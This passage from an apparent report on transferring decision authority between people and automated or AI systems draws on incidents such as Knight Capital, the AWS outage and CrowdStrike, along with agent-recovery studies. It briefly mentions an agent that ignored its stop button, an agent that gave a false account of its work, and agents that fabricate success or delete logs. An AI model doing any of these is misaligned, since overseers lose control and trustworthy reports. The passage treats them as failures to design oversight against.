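The average car waits about 15 minutes. A shared cause brings requests all at once instead of spreading them out over time as independent requests would be, so the average number of requests in normal conditions is a poor guide to the staff the company needs. Doubling the staff would still leave a 15-minute queue, and clearing it within one minute would take 300 people.

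Reducing the number of requests people must answer helps much more. If only one car in 20 needed to ask, the original 10 people could clear the queue in 90 seconds. Since all the cars have much the same question, one person might also answer it once for the whole area, provided the cars could still stop for local hazards.

The calculation also shows a weakness in Section 8's formula for approval gates. The formula treats the loss from waiting as fixed for each request, but when every machine sends a request at the same time, that loss rises with the length of the queue.

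As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It has since responded to the failed transfer by giving the cars more authority. They now get more information about regional power cuts so that they can act more decisively without overwhelming the remote staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025).

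The update deals with a cause that Waymo has already seen, but an earthquake or a flood could bring a different surge of questions. The cars also need a fallback that works whatever the cause, such as parking out of the way if nobody answers within a minute. Companies that run hundreds of AI agents face the same problem, because a failed login service could make every agent ask the same analyst for help.

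### No prepared way to take over at Knight Capital

Staff at the US trading firm Knight Capital had the authority to stop their system on August 1, 2012, but had no plan for doing so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to the preceding days, when a technician installed new order-routing code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. The old function also no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it would keep trading.

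Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent out millions of orders of its own.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and heavy trading made the screen's figures late and inaccurate.

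Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The orders stopped after about 45 minutes, leaving Knight with unintended holdings of $3.5 billion in shares and $3.15 billion in short positions, or bets that prices would fall. It lost more than $460 million.

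Removing the newest code made the fault worse because the technicians had misdiagnosed the cause, though it is often a sensible response to a sudden fault. Disconnecting the order router would not have required a diagnosis, which is the main argument for halting a process (Section 5). The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, though some of it depended on how Knight later got rid of the shares. The router normally carried about 1 percent of US share trading, so disconnecting it would have cost Knight some business, but probably far less than $10 million a minute.

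The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid a $12 million fine (*Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013) and agreed to have an independent consultant review its controls, including its incident response plans.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to do this. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices. Knight corrected that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

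### Automation that had to be switched off at Amazon

Late on October 19, 2025, automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, erased the network addresses of a major database service in Virginia. Many apps and websites stopped working. Amazon's summary attributes the outage to a conflict between two copies of a program that updates address records. One copy, running late, replaced a new set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service's address record empty.

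The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. By then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had fallen too far behind to catch up. The engineers had no established recovery procedure for this, and they tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

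Other automation then interfered with the recovery. AWS uses health checks to find servers that have stopped working and direct traffic away from them. That morning, the checks began testing new servers before their network connections were ready. Servers failed one check and passed the next, so the automation kept removing working equipment and putting it back. Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover that had been taking whole groups of equipment out of service, which made the working equipment available again.

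The engineers had authority over the automation throughout, but it kept acting on misleading measurements for almost three hours after the alarm while they worked. MCAS on the 737 MAX similarly repeated an action that the pilots were trying to correct (Section 9). Removing a few faulty servers normally protects customers, but it causes a shortage of servers when the measurements are wrong across much of the system.

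Turning off automatic failover also left AWS with less protection against a real equipment failure for four and a half hours, until 2:09 p.m. An organization therefore needs to know in advance which protections it can do without, for how long, and who will take over their functions.

Amazon disabled the address-updating programs worldwide until it could fix them. It also said it would limit how much equipment a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail.

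### Early signs and countermeasures

As with incident speeds (Section 6), published cases over-represent failures, because successful transfers rarely get an official investigation. The 13 airspeed events that French investigators compared with Flight 447 are an exception, though they include only flights with enough data to study. They show that crews could take over when an autopilot disconnected in cruise, whereas Flight 447 alone might suggest that pilots can't.

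A company that wants to learn which transfers work should therefore record routine transfers as well as failed ones. Some of the early signs in the table would show up only in records of routine transfers.

| Kind of failure | Early sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt handback (Air France 447) | People get through minor handbacks without using the official procedure | Practice unexpected handbacks, keep the system steady first, and remove advice based on bad data |
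| Two authorities at once (Überlingen) | Manuals disagree about whose order comes first | Set one priority rule for everyone and automatically notify whoever loses authority |
| Too many requests at once (Waymo) | Many machines would ask for help for the same reason | Let one answer cover many machines, and give each a safe fallback if nobody replies |
| No prepared way to take over (Knight Capital) | Staff can't say when they would disconnect the system, and exceeding a limit stops nothing | Connect limits to an automatic stop, and diagnose the fault afterward |
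| Automation that obstructs recovery (AWS) | The automation repeatedly removes and restores the same equipment | Cap how much it can change at once, and rehearse working with it switched off |

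## How to make a shift of authority visible and reversible

A shift of authority is visible when everyone it affects can tell who holds which decision, why, and until when. In several of the failures in Section 10, people lacked some of this information. The Air France copilots had not settled who was in charge, and the Zurich controller did not know that the Boeing was already obeying TCAS. At 3 a.m., a shift affects more people than the analyst. A technician who finds three servers disconnected without explanation may reconnect them.

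Revoking the agent's authority does not undo what it has already done (Section 1), so revocation and reversal need separate preparation.

### Mode displays and spoken handovers

In an airliner, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display shows which automation modes are controlling thrust, climb or descent, and direction, and which will start once some condition is met. On many aircraft, a box surrounds a new mode for about ten seconds, and airlines commonly have pilots read changes aloud.

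An accurate display can still mislead. In 1992 an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the likely cause was a mode error, in which a pilot entered a command without changing the autopilot's mode. The crew probably wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode the digits 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute, which was far too steep. Airbus later changed the display to show the descent rate in full. An agent's status line should be similarly explicit, since "Protecting file servers" could mean that the agent is watching them or has disconnected them.

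The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) teaches pilots to hand over the controls with a three-part spoken exchange, no part of which the Air France copilots used. One pilot says "You have the flight controls," the other answers "I have the flight controls," and the first repeats "You have the flight controls." The repetition confirms that the first pilot heard the answer and has let go.

Emergency services in the United States transfer command with a briefing, face to face if possible, and then tell everyone involved the time of the change. Under Google's similar published guidance for software incidents, the outgoing commander asks the successor to accept the role explicitly and stays on the call until they do, while a shared document lists who holds each role. With an AI agent, the confirmation has to come from the system that controls access, because the agent could write "You have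 control" while its own credentials still work.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that shows who owns each task. The digital assistant has three modes. It can inform the controller, recommend an action and wait for confirmation, or start an action and announce it so that the controller can veto it. Keeping aircraft apart is always the controller's task. The researchers refined the design in workshops with expert controllers, so the study shows what controllers would accept but not whether they would work more safely.

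### A handover procedure tested in hospitals

Hospitals have measured the effects of I-PASS, a structured handover procedure for doctors changing shifts. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then restates the main points.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared nine hospitals in the United States and Canada in the six months before and after they introduced the I-PASS handoff program. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Harm from preventable errors fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Harm that better handoffs could not have prevented barely changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from treating healthier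 patients. The doctors who judged the suspected errors did not know which period each came from.

The study had no control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. I-PASS also came with workshops, observation and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much the restating contributed.

Later results are weaker. *在阿根廷的儿科重症监护病房中改善交接和减少不良事件的计划的实施* (2021), a Chinese summary of a randomized trial in Argentine pediatric intensive care units, reports that staff followed the handoff procedure much more closely but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 patient days. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 26 percent. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that surgical teams kept to the handoff format for 18 months, but the patient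 outcomes compared in the study, such as readmissions, did not change significantly. Hospitals can clearly get staff to pass on more complete information, but this does not always prevent harm.

All of these handovers were between people. When an analyst takes over from an agent, restating may be the most useful part, because it can reveal a misunderstanding before the analyst acts on it. The customer-service products in Section 7 pass on a summary without this check.

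### An emergency landing with the wrong explanation

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is fixed-rule automation for aircraft whose pilots can no longer fly. It chooses an airport, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can start by itself after a loss of cabin pressure.

Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025. A King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing away from Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland engaged, and they chose to leave it on. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the operator's reasons, which included icing, mountains and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function," meaning the pilots could only keep all of the automation or cancel all of it.

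Meanwhile the King Air kept broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" along with its position, its runway and the minutes until landing. A controller told another pilot that the King Air had no working radio, then cleared the King Air to land on any runway. One of its pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The aircraft landed safely.

The broadcasts told everyone nearby where and when the aircraft would land, but gave the wrong reason. Autoland had detected a loss of pressure, and its designers had assumed it would fly only when the crew could not. According to The Air Current, this assumption also let Garmin certify the system to a lower reliability standard than airliners' automatic landing systems. The flight manual limits Autoland's use to emergencies caused by incapacitation, and does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again.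 Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that Garmin has said it is learning from the event and that the FAA is investigating.

A message such as "cabin pressure lost, automatic landing" would have been true whether or not the pilots were conscious. Letting them correct the message without cancelling the landing would have been better still. An agent guarding file servers should likewise record "no answer to two calls by 3:06" instead of "analyst unavailable," because the analyst may be awake and already working on the problem.

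### Revoking authority

A grant of authority with an expiry time ends even if no one remembers to cancel it. The agent in Section 1 may isolate up to five servers between midnight and 7 a.m. The five-server limit caps the damage it can do overnight, and its authority lapses in the morning.

The rules for expiry should cover unfinished work. If the agent's authority expires at 7 a.m. while it is halfway through changing 40 passwords, an abrupt stop could lock people out of their accounts. The agent should be able to complete or undo the current step but start nothing new, and the servers it has isolated should stay disconnected (Section 9).

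Sometimes a person has to end the grant early. A stop button inside the agent's own software works only if the agent obeys it, and the message-deleting agent in Section 8 did not. It is more reliable to disable the agent's account in the access system or block its network connection, using controls the agent has no permission to change. The agent should not be able to change its logs either. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) lists fabricating success and deleting evidence among known agent failures, and recommends audit records that agents cannot modify.

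Revocation can also take effect late. Some systems accept a digital pass until it expires, without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. If passes last an hour, an agent whose rights the analyst withdraws at 3:10 could keep acting until 4:10. Five-minute passes cut the delay to at most five minutes, but an attack on the service that issues them could then disable the agent when the company needs it. The analyst also has to cancel any jobs the agent has scheduled and any rights it has passed to other agents, much as a trading kill switch cancels a firm's unfilled orders.

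Switching authority back and forth can be worse than leaving it with either the person or the agent, because each switch takes time and creates doubt about who is in charge. Suppose the agent takes over whenever more than 200 files change in a minute and hands back when the number drops below 200. Ransomware that pauses every few minutes would cause a switch each time it stopped or resumed. Engineers avoid this by using a different threshold for each direction. The agent could take over at 200 and offer to hand back only after the number has stayed below 20 for ten minutes. A person should still be able to take over at any time, and the agent should not then take the decision back on the same evidence (Section 9).

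### A written record of what the agent may do

A company needs to write these limits down somewhere. In a 2026 survey that the security specialist Lenny Zeltser cites, 39 percent of organizations said they used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table with one row for each kind of security work in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. A summary that Zeltser wrote for SANS, a security training organization, describes five levels:

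- Manual: a person does the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI acts after a person approves.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts and a person audits it afterward.

Authority, as defined in Section 1, begins at the Conditional level. Each kind of action gets its own level, as in this row for the file servers, which uses Zeltser's headings with invented entries.

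| Heading | Entry for ransomware on the file servers |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reading logs: Independent. Isolating up to five servers: Conditional. Restoring files: Supervised. Wiping servers: Manual. |
| Accountable person | The head of security |
| Gate | The analyst approves a sixth isolation and can reverse any of the first five |
| Residual risk | A false alarm stops overnight work; the five-server cap limits the disruption |
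| Reevaluation trigger | Two healthy servers isolated in one quarter, a new version of the AI model, or March 31 |

The new model version matters because the agent earned its level under the old one. The matrix sets policy for months, so during an attack people need a separate record of who has the authority to decide at that moment.

### Four ways to reverse an action

Reversal is easiest when a company prepares for it before anyone acts. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. If it quarantines them instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore a legitimate message, and the company can safely let the agent work alone.

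| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save a copy of the system before changing it | Restoring it loses later work, and an intruder may have deleted or infected the copy |
| Staged rollout | Change a few machines, check them, then continue | Often too slow while an attack is spreading |
| Compensating action | Offset something nobody can take back, such as refunding a payment | Somebody has to devise one for each action |
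| Undo | Reverse the recorded steps, newest first | Can erase changes that other people have made since |

*Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that engineers normally write compensating actions when they design a process, because they know its steps in advance. An AI agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody may have prepared a way to offset them.

People also underestimate how often they will need to reverse an AI's actions. In Gibson (2026), *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, the consultant Sasha Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept having to reverse 1 or 2 percent of an agent's immediate actions by hand because they were mistakes. With the error rates in Section 3's example, about 91 percent of interventions would be mistaken, and a company using that detector would be reconnecting servers every week.

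An agent also has to know what it has already done. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting an action succeed and then dropping the confirmation. An agent that repeats the action may charge a customer twice. In the main experiment, two small AI models completed 84 percent of tasks under normal conditions, but recovered from a lost confirmation in only 47 percent of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Newer commercial models did no better. When the receiving system recognized repeated requests and ignored them, the commercial models recovered in 97 percent of cases, because this safeguard did not depend on the agent.

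Interruptions partway through a change were harder to recover from. In four tasks with several linked steps, agents that retried without checking the state of the system never recovered. Agents that checked first recovered 26 percent of the time, and all of those recoveries were on one task. An analyst who revokes an agent's rights in the middle of such a change could cause the same problem.

### An AI system that undoes its own repairs

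STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a group of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud services. It is built around the rule that a failed repair must not leave the service worse than before. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read data. A third agent makes repairs, and a fourth, which follows fixed rules, undoes them. The repair and undo agents cannot make changes at the same time.

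Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the service and scores how bad the situation is:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × lost capacity

The weights *w* reflect how much each problem matters. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is higher afterward, the undo agent reverses the changes, newest first, and the repair agent can try something else. Otherwise, the changes stay. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

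Chen and colleagues prove that severity is never higher after an attempted repair than before it, provided the undo works perfectly and nobody else makes changes. In one of their examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 30 and the undo returns it to 15. But customers still experience the worse incident during the attempt. The severity score also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as leaked data.

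The researchers tested STRATUS on 13 simulated faults with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless the system first cleared away the failed attempt. The test is small, though. On a second set of 18 faults, eight of the nine repairs relied on a simulation quirk that made faults disappear after a restart.

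In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), some of whom also built STRATUS, retested it on 90 problems with a newer model. STRATUS fixed 78.5 percent, slightly more than Claude Code with the same model (75.6 percent), and they credit its undo feature. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fixed 61.1 percent and Claude Code fixed 76.3 percent. A passing disturbance may raise severity and make STRATUS undo a good repair, but these scores cannot confirm this.

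Long-running work looks even harder. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests repair agents in long continuous runs. The agents repaired almost no faults, and nearly half of the actions by two of the methods hit no live fault. A person may later have to find and reverse each useless change.

Undoing an action can also help an attacker. Reconnecting an isolated server restores the company's service but may restore the intruder's access too, so the analyst needs to check the server first.

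### A faulty update that CrowdStrike withdrew in 78 minutes

At 4:09 a.m. UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. The software tried to read data that wasn't there, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 5:27, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million other computers had crashed.

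Many of the affected computers crashed again at every restart, before they could download a corrected file. Staff had to start them in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and on encrypted computers they first had to find a recovery key. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of the affected software was running again. CrowdStrike had stopped the harm from spreading in little over an hour, but the repairs took days because the update had disabled the channel for delivering the fix.

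CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, but not this kind of update. It has since started staging these updates too. If it had first sent the update to 1 percent of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. If each repair took 15 minutes, the repairs would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million.

An agent that isolates servers can cause the same problem by cutting the connection it would need to reconnect them. The company should test that its staff can restore an isolated server without the agent.

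### A transfer record for the ransomware attack

The record below combines elements of I-PASS, incident command and Zeltser's matrix with lessons from the failures in Section 10. Nobody has tested it in this form. In this example, the alarm came at 3:00 a.m., and neither the analyst nor the deputy answered. The agent took over at 3:06, and the analyst has now called in.

| Field | Entry at 3:14 a.m. |
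|---|---|
| Holder | The AI agent, since 3:06. The head of security is accountable. |
| Scope | May isolate up to five file servers and has isolated three. May not restore files, wipe servers or change passwords. |
| Trigger | Over 200 files changed in a minute on server 2; a separate counter agreed. No answer to two calls by 3:06. |
| Expiry | No new isolations after 3:36. Isolated servers stay disconnected until a person reconnects them. |
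| Actions taken | 3:06, isolated servers 2 and 4. 3:09, isolated server 5. The network equipment confirms all three. Reconnecting takes about 2 minutes each. The overnight billing run has stopped and must start again from the beginning. |
| Open uncertainties | Someone changed the backup job yesterday, which could explain the file changes. Nobody knows whether data has left the network. |
| How to take over | Call the incident line, say "I have the file servers," and restate which servers are disconnected and what is still unknown. Wait for the access system to confirm the change. If the agent keeps acting, disable its account from the security console. |

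The list of actions should come from the network equipment and access system where possible, since the Replit agent in Section 9 gave a false account of its own work. The company should keep the record where neither the agent nor an intruder can alter it, and where staff can read it if the network is down. Everyone who can reconnect a server should see the same version. The record also needs a rule for which order to follow when two conflict, like the aviation rule that pilots follow a TCAS order over a controller's.

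### The time that records and confirmations take

This record requires little form-filling while ransomware spreads, because most of it exists before the attack. The company can write the scope, expiry rule and takeover instructions in advance, and software can fill in the trigger and the actions as they happen. Only the uncertainties need to be thought through during the incident, and the agent can draft those for the analyst to check.

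*Improving Accuracy of Handoff by Implementing an Electronic Health Record–generated Tool* (Koo, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) describes generating a hospital's handover document from patient records, because doctors make mistakes when they type it by hand. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors. In the nine-hospital study, spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient with I-PASS, compared with 2.4 before it.

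Restating the situation takes time during the incident. Under the assumptions in Section 4, waiting ten minutes into the attack adds 4 points of harm a minute, so a 15-second restatement adds 1 point. If a misunderstanding would lower the value of the analyst's decision from 100 points to 80, restating is worthwhile when it prevents a misunderstanding in more than 5 percent of handovers. The delay does less harm if the agent has already contained the attack. An event like the 27-second Iberian collapse leaves no time for a handover or restatement, and people can only use the record afterward to explain what the machines did.

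### Which measures have evidence behind them

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Structured handover with restating | Measured in hospitals; information improved consistently, harm only sometimes |
| Ignoring repeated requests | Tested with AI agents in simulated business systems |
| Undo before retrying | Tested with AI agents on simulated cloud faults |
| Display of who owns each task | Discussed with air traffic controllers in workshops |
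| Staged rollout | Long industry experience, including failures without it |
| Expiring grants, outside stop controls, separate thresholds for each direction | Recommended, with sound engineering reasons |
| Autonomy matrix | Recommended by its designer and others |
| Transfer record | Untested synthesis |

A company could test the transfer record cheaply in drills. It would give half its analysts the record and the other half the agent's ordinary log, then ask each analyst after two minutes who has authority to decide, which servers are disconnected and what the agent may still do. Some records should contain a false entry to test whether analysts check the important facts before acting.
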